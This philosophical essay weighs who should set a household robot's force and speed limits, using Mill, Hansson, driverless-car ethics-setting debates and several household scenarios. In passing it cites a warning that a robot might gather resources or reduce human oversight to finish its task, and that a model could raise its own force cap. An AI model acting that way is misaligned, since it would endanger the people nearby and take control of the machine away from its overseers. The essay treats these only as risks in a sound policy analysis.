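Someone might claim the right to set a household robot's limits on five main grounds. The most familiar is ownership, since people may usually do as they like with what they have bought. The second is exposure, which gives a claim to anyone the robot could injure. The third is knowledge, which favours whoever best understands what the robot will do or knows best who is likely to be in its way. The fourth is accountability, which favours whoever has to answer for an injury. The fifth is democratic authority, which belongs to officials whom voters can remove and lets them bind people who disagree.

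| Candidate | Ownership | Exposure | Knowledge | Accountability | Democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Only of robots it rents out | None | Of the machine | Strong | None |
| Owner | Yes | Yes, if at home | Of the home | Some | None |
| Other adult residents | Sometimes shared | Yes | Of the home | Little | None |
| Bystanders | None | Yes | Little | None | None |
| Carers | None | Yes, while present | Of the person they look after | Some, if paid | None |
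| Standards bodies | None | None | Of many machines | Little | Indirect at best |
| Legislators | None | No more than anyone | Little | To voters | Yes |
| The robot's own model | None | None | Of the moment | None | None |

None of the four candidates has a strong claim on every ground, and the owner's claim is weaker when the robot works in someone else's home. Live Science's *Have your say* reports that Tau Robotics has begun hiring out robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 homes. If ownership settled the matter, Tau would decide how much force those robots may use in its customers' homes.

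The manufacturer knows how often the arm fails, and the owner knows that a nephew visits on Fridays, but neither fact determines how much risk is worth taking. 1X initially blocks NEO from cooking, while UniX AI, a Chinese company, promotes a wheeled humanoid that fries eggs. The robots differ, but the companies may also disagree about what risk is acceptable, and engineering knowledge cannot settle that question. Experts can also be wrong, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for a non-expert, this possibility may be the largest part of the risk.

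The robot's model has current information about what is happening in the kitchen, which nobody setting a limit in advance can have. But it cannot compensate anyone, and a force cap does not constrain a model that may raise it. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot might gather resources or reduce human oversight to help it finish its task. Letting the model do less than the limits allow is much less dangerous. Tsai and colleagues note that an authorised command is not necessarily safe, and want a robot to slow down or refuse if someone orders it to move at an unsafe speed.

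### Putting other people at risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. In his example, an officer may hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge only might collapse and he knows this, he may decide for himself whether to cross. By the same reasoning, an owner who lives alone may choose a powerful robot once she understands what it could do to her.

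Mill's principle of liberty stops protecting an owner's choice when that choice poses a "definite risk of damage" to someone else, unless that person freely agrees and hasn't been deceived. A man who doubles the speed of the robot's arm while his daughter plays on the floor therefore can't appeal to his own liberty, because the arm could hit her. His wife can accept the risk for herself, but his daughter can't, because Mill explicitly excluded children from the principle.

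Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Someone who makes toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this: treating a risk as a violation of someone's rights only above a certain threshold, or allowing the risk but requiring compensation for it. It finds serious practical problems with both. *Risk Ethics* notes that nobody has proposed a credible way to work out the threshold, and that it would be odd to set one without considering the benefits of the risky activity.

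The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a different solution. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian, for example, accepts some danger from other people's cars and benefits from ambulances and deliveries in return. Hansson also objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits, because the total can be favorable even if one person suffers all the harm. The earlier calculation of when a cap is worthwhile has this flaw, since it weighs a child's burns against the time adults save.

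*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One person can have several roles, and some combinations are ethically suspect. A robot owner who lives alone has all three, which is unproblematic. A toddler in the home is exposed but gains little and decides nothing, while the manufacturer decides and profits without being exposed.

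These arguments show that the toddler deserves protection, but nobody can derive from them whether the arm should stop at 80 newtons or 140, so someone has to choose the limit. This is a good reason to involve a public authority, because bystanders (or their parents) can at least vote on who runs it, but they have no vote at 1X.

### Settings that answer for the user

The philosopher Jason Millar argues that a device can act as a moral proxy, meaning that its settings determine the answer to a moral question on someone's behalf. In his example, a heart patient has an implanted defibrillator that will try to resuscitate her as long as it is active. If she doesn't want resuscitation and cannot get the device switched off, the people who control the setting have made an end-of-life decision for her. Millar compares this to the old practice of doctors deciding what was best for patients without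 asking them.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) cites Millar's conclusion that designers should build in options and leave moral choices to users where they reasonably can. Designers who make a robot refuse to lift its disabled owner make a moral decision for her, because they put her safety ahead of her independence. Millar's reasoning is persuasive when the user's own life or body is at stake, but it gives her no authority to decide for a visiting child, since she would then be acting paternalistically herself.

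In *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies*, Schiaffonati lists opaque design choices among the dangers of devices deliberately designed to influence moral behaviour. An owner who doesn't know that the maker has capped her robot's lifting force may think its motors are weak and never ask for the cap to be changed. Makers should at least publish the limits they set and their reasons.

Paternalism is a particular danger for older people, because relatives and care providers often choose their equipment. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), name six values that should guide the design of care robots: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They generally put autonomy first when these values conflict, and they hold that older adults should be as free as younger ones to take risks with their own lives.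 By this reasoning, an 80-year-old may accept the risk of having a robot carry a hot pan past her chair, just as a 40-year-old may accept the risk of carrying one on a bad ankle.

### The ethical knob and the mandatory setting

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about driverless cars. Suppose a car can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by swerving into a wall, which may kill its passenger. Contissa and colleagues imagine an "ethical knob" with which the passenger chooses in advance whether the car should favour her, favour others or treat everyone equally. In a more detailed version, she gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the pedestrian's gets the rest. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and takes the action with the lower result.

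Suppose she sets the weight on her own life to 0.6, leaving 0.4 for the pedestrian's. Swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing her, and staying on course has a 0.7 probability of killing the pedestrian. The car compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and stays on course. With equal weights, it would have compared 0.25 with 0.35 and swerved.

Contissa and colleagues think that regulators or courts should determine how selfish a setting may be, that selfish users should pay more for insurance, and that a maker should be liable if the knob permits an illegal choice. In their proposal, the knob has no effect when the passenger is in no danger, and the car simply minimises deaths. The owner of a robot that carries tea past a toddler usually risks only a delay, so their defence of the knob doesn't extend to her choice of setting.

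A setting that let the owner adjust how convenience is weighed against injury would allow much worse decisions. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 50 cents to the owner, but bringing it now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of scalding a child. If the child's family values avoiding the scald at $20,000, the expected harm is $20, and a robot that weighted everyone's interests equally would wait. If the owner could count her own interests 49 times as heavily, the tea would count for $24.50 and the robot would bring it without waiting.

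Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous cars*, argue that all cars should have the same mandatory setting for whom to protect in a crash, because personal settings would leave even selfish people worse off. In their example, three people travel in two cars, each is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, and the people in one of the cars must die. If every car minimises deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own passengers and chance determines which car gets to choose, half of the crashes kill one person and half kill two, an average of 1.5. Each person's risk of dying in such a crash therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

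Nobody can avoid this by choosing well. The table gives the risk for Johanna, a driver in the example, assuming her setting applies to whichever car she is in.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others choose, and the same is true for each of them. So they all choose it, and each faces a risk of 1/2 when it could have been 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices produce a worse result for everyone. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require cars to minimise harm to all the people affected.

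The argument for a common limit applies to homes only where people endanger one another about equally. In a group of families who often visit each other, for example, each might gain $200 a year in convenience from a faster robot arm, while each fast robot causes $300 a year in expected injuries to the other families' children. If they all choose the fast arm, each is $100 worse off. No family gains by slowing only its own robot, so a common limit would help them all.

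In most homes, a robot's owner can endanger others without facing the same danger from them. A toddler, for instance, has no robot of his own. His parents also care about him much more than drivers care about strangers, so they have less reason to set their robot's power selfishly. A mandatory limit to protect him therefore has to rest on the harm principle, which allows restrictions on people to prevent harm to others. An owner who lives alone endangers mainly herself, so there is hardly any case for imposing a limit on her.

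In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and proposes a car with no rule for choosing between lives. He thinks a personal setting lets people sacrifice others for selfish reasons, while a mandatory one takes moral decisions away from individuals and lets the state use some people merely as a means of saving others. He argues that a democratic vote would not help, because a majority can be wrong about what is right.

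A household robot needs a speed limit, but it doesn't need a rule about whom to sacrifice, because it can usually stop or put down what it's carrying. Limiting its arm speed also doesn't sacrifice anyone in the way that steering a car into a pedestrian does. Bracanović's point about majorities is fair, but a vote on a speed limit only has to settle a practical question in a way that people who disagree can accept and later change, and it can do that without revealing a moral truth.

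### What people say when asked

There seems to be no good survey of who should set a home robot's limits. The Live Science poll covers only whether readers would trust a humanoid with their chores. The nearest evidence is a 2014 reader poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, in which roughly a hundred people said who should determine how a driverless car reacts if it has to kill either its passenger or a child. About 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

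A small group of robotics website readers is not representative, but their low support for makers is striking because makers set most of a robot's limits today. Bracanović cites a poll, apparently the same one, in which 64% would sacrifice the child to save themselves. If it is the same poll, the support for letting passengers decide may partly reflect respondents' wish to protect themselves, and it is a poor reason to give owners control over a risk to others.

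In online surveys of Americans in 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that most people approved of driverless cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. In one survey of 393 people, the median stated likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 out of 100 if the government required it to minimise deaths, and 59 if it did not. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* explains that such a rule could lead to more deaths if it delayed a safer technology. The same concern applies to home robots only if they are safer than the people who now do the chores. Robots may be safer at lifting an adult, but nobody has shown that they are safer at carrying boiling water.

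Draper and Sorell later tested their six values on 123 people in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The participants were older people, family carers and professional carers. They discussed scenarios in which an older person and someone else disagreed about how to use a robot. Participants preferred persuasion and compromise, and many wanted the parties to agree on rules before the robot arrived. They tended to rank autonomy above the other values, though safety sometimes came first. Focus groups are better for learning how people reason than for measuring how many hold each view, but of the studies, these come closest to real disputes in a home.

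### Four households

A woman who uses a wheelchair and lives alone might want a robot strong enough to lift her out of bed. She would pay for it, benefit from it and bear the risk of being dropped. Mill, Millar, and Sorell and Draper would all let her decide. If the robot lifts her four times a day and drops her once in 10,000 lifts, she will fall about once every seven years. She may well prefer that to waiting for a carer every morning. But only the maker can estimate the failure rate, so her consent means little unless the maker tells her what it is.

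The owner may decide whether the robot lifts her, because it is hers and she bears the risk, but that doesn't settle what it may do near her cleaner or her niece. Allowing full force only while she holds a switch would not protect them if a robot heavy enough to lift her fell over. Her right to choose also doesn't oblige any company to sell her such a robot, and a manufacturer that fears lawsuits may refuse. A public authority could help by creating a separate class of lifting robots with its own tests, much as European law treats fast e-bikes separately from ordinary ones.

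In another home, the parents of a toddler disagree. The father wants the robot to cook while he works, and the mother wants to keep the ban on heat. Ownership, knowledge of the home and responsibility for the child can't break the tie, because the parents share all three. The toddler's exposure to harm can, so either parent should be able to lower a limit, but both should have to agree to raise it.

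If both parents must approve a setting, and each independently approves a dangerous one 10% of the time, it will pass only 1% of the time. But if each wrongly rejects a safe setting 10% of the time, it will be blocked 19% of the time. The inconvenience may also fall on only one parent. If a parent who never cooks vetoes the robot's cooking, his partner has to cook instead. The veto should therefore cover only risks to the child, and lapse while the child is out of the house.

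A woman with dementia lives at home with a robot, and her daughter pays the subscription and controls the account from another city. The daughter knows about her mother's falls, but she also has her own interests, since a cautious setting could spare her worry and a stronger robot could save her a visit. Her position is suspect because she makes the decision and can benefit from it while her mother bears the risk.

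Holding a robot's account doesn't make someone a legal guardian. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions and requires a separate assessment of capacity for each decision. A mother whose daughter holds the account may understand that tea can burn her but be unable to judge a force limit. In that case, she should decide about the tea, and her daughter should set the force limit in her mother's interests. If the mother no longer understands that hot drinks are dangerous either, her daughter's knowledge counts for more, but the mother's wishes still matter.

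The hardest request would be for the robot to keep an adult in the household indoors at night. A robot strong enough to steady someone on the stairs is probably strong enough to hold them back at the front door. Restraining an adult requires legal authority, which a subscription doesn't provide, so the manufacturer shouldn't offer restraint as an ordinary household setting.

A dinner guest has the weakest position of all. Nobody asked him about the robot, he gains little or nothing from it, and he may not know that his host has unlocked a higher power level. Entering her home doesn't mean he has given informed consent to that level. But if every guest had to agree to every setting, each could veto how the host runs her home, including whether the robot lifts her out of bed.

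Hansson's idea of a fair system works better here. The guest can accept a small risk in other people's homes if they accept the same risk in his, and if someone keeps that risk low everywhere. Because he is exposed to the risk, he has a claim to a common limit on robots' power and to a way of stopping the robot, but no claim to choose his host's settings. If he has no robot and is unusually frail, the exchange is less fair, and the host should reduce the robot's power or switch it off when he asks.

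### Splitting the decision

The cases suggest that a public authority should set the robot's maximum power, to protect guests and children, and that the manufacturer should set the default, because it knows the machine. The household would choose a setting within the authority's limit, and anyone present could stop the robot. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, defends a similar hybrid for cars, with mandatory default settings and limited user control.

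The power to stop the robot needs safeguards. If the guest shouts "stop" while the robot is lifting the woman from her bed, it must lower her safely before it stops. An abusive partner could also stop the robot to leave her stranded, so she has to be able to restart it herself. A child might stop it repeatedly for fun, but most families could tolerate that.

A more serious objection is that large makers may end up setting the ceiling themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Makers already supply many of the experts on standards committees, and they could press for a ceiling just above the power of their own robots, or for expensive tests that keep out competitors. A test that costs $5 million adds $50 to the price of each robot for a maker that sells 100,000.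 For a maker that sells 1,000, it adds $5,000, which is more than the price of Unitree's R1.

The risk that manufacturers will capture the authority is a reason to keep the ceiling simple. Anyone can check a limit on force or speed with a gauge, while a requirement for "adequate judgement" would be much easier to interpret in manufacturers' favour. The authority could also publish injury reports and pay burns doctors and disabled people to take part. Even so, a captured authority might set a ceiling little better than the one manufacturers would choose alone, and its official status might discourage people from questioning it.

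Some owners will bypass the ceiling, as some riders do with e-bikes. Suppose 2% of owners modify their robots so that the arms move four times as fast, and that harm is proportional to the energy of a blow, which would be 16 times as high. Average harm across all homes would then be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 16 = 1.3 times the level with full compliance. If there were no ceiling and half of all owners chose the fast setting, it would be 8.5 times that level. A ceiling that some owners bypass can therefore still prevent most of the harm. More owners will bypass it if it blocks ordinary chores, which is another reason for a separate class of lifting robots. Guests in a modified home would still face the higher risk, so the robot should visibly show that someone has tampered with it.

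Remote updates could undermine this division of authority, because the manufacturer can use them to change the default, the household's settings and perhaps the upper limit. An update that raises the arm speed would expose a toddler to a risk the parents didn't choose. If the manufacturer reduces the lifting force after an accident elsewhere, a wheelchair user who relies on the robot could be unable to get out of bed.

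One remedy is to treat increases and reductions differently. An increase would need the household's consent and could not exceed the public ceiling. An urgent reduction could take effect at once, but the maker would have to explain it and arrange other help for anyone who depends on the robot. Without that duty, a maker could cut the limits whenever it received bad publicity and leave customers without the help they need.

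Such rules will not stop attackers. Sinha and colleagues point out that many models that control robots are too large to run on board, so the robots rely on a connection to distant computers, which an attacker could use to send unauthorised movement commands. If the ceiling is part of the same software, one break-in could remove it from thousands of robots. A separate controller that accepts no remote changes would prevent this, but nobody could lower the ceiling quickly if new research showed that 140 newtons is too much for a toddler's chest.

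A controller could instead let people reduce the robot's force remotely but require someone beside the robot to confirm an increase. An attacker could still disable the robot by reducing its force to zero, so the woman who relies on it to get out of bed would need another way to call for help.
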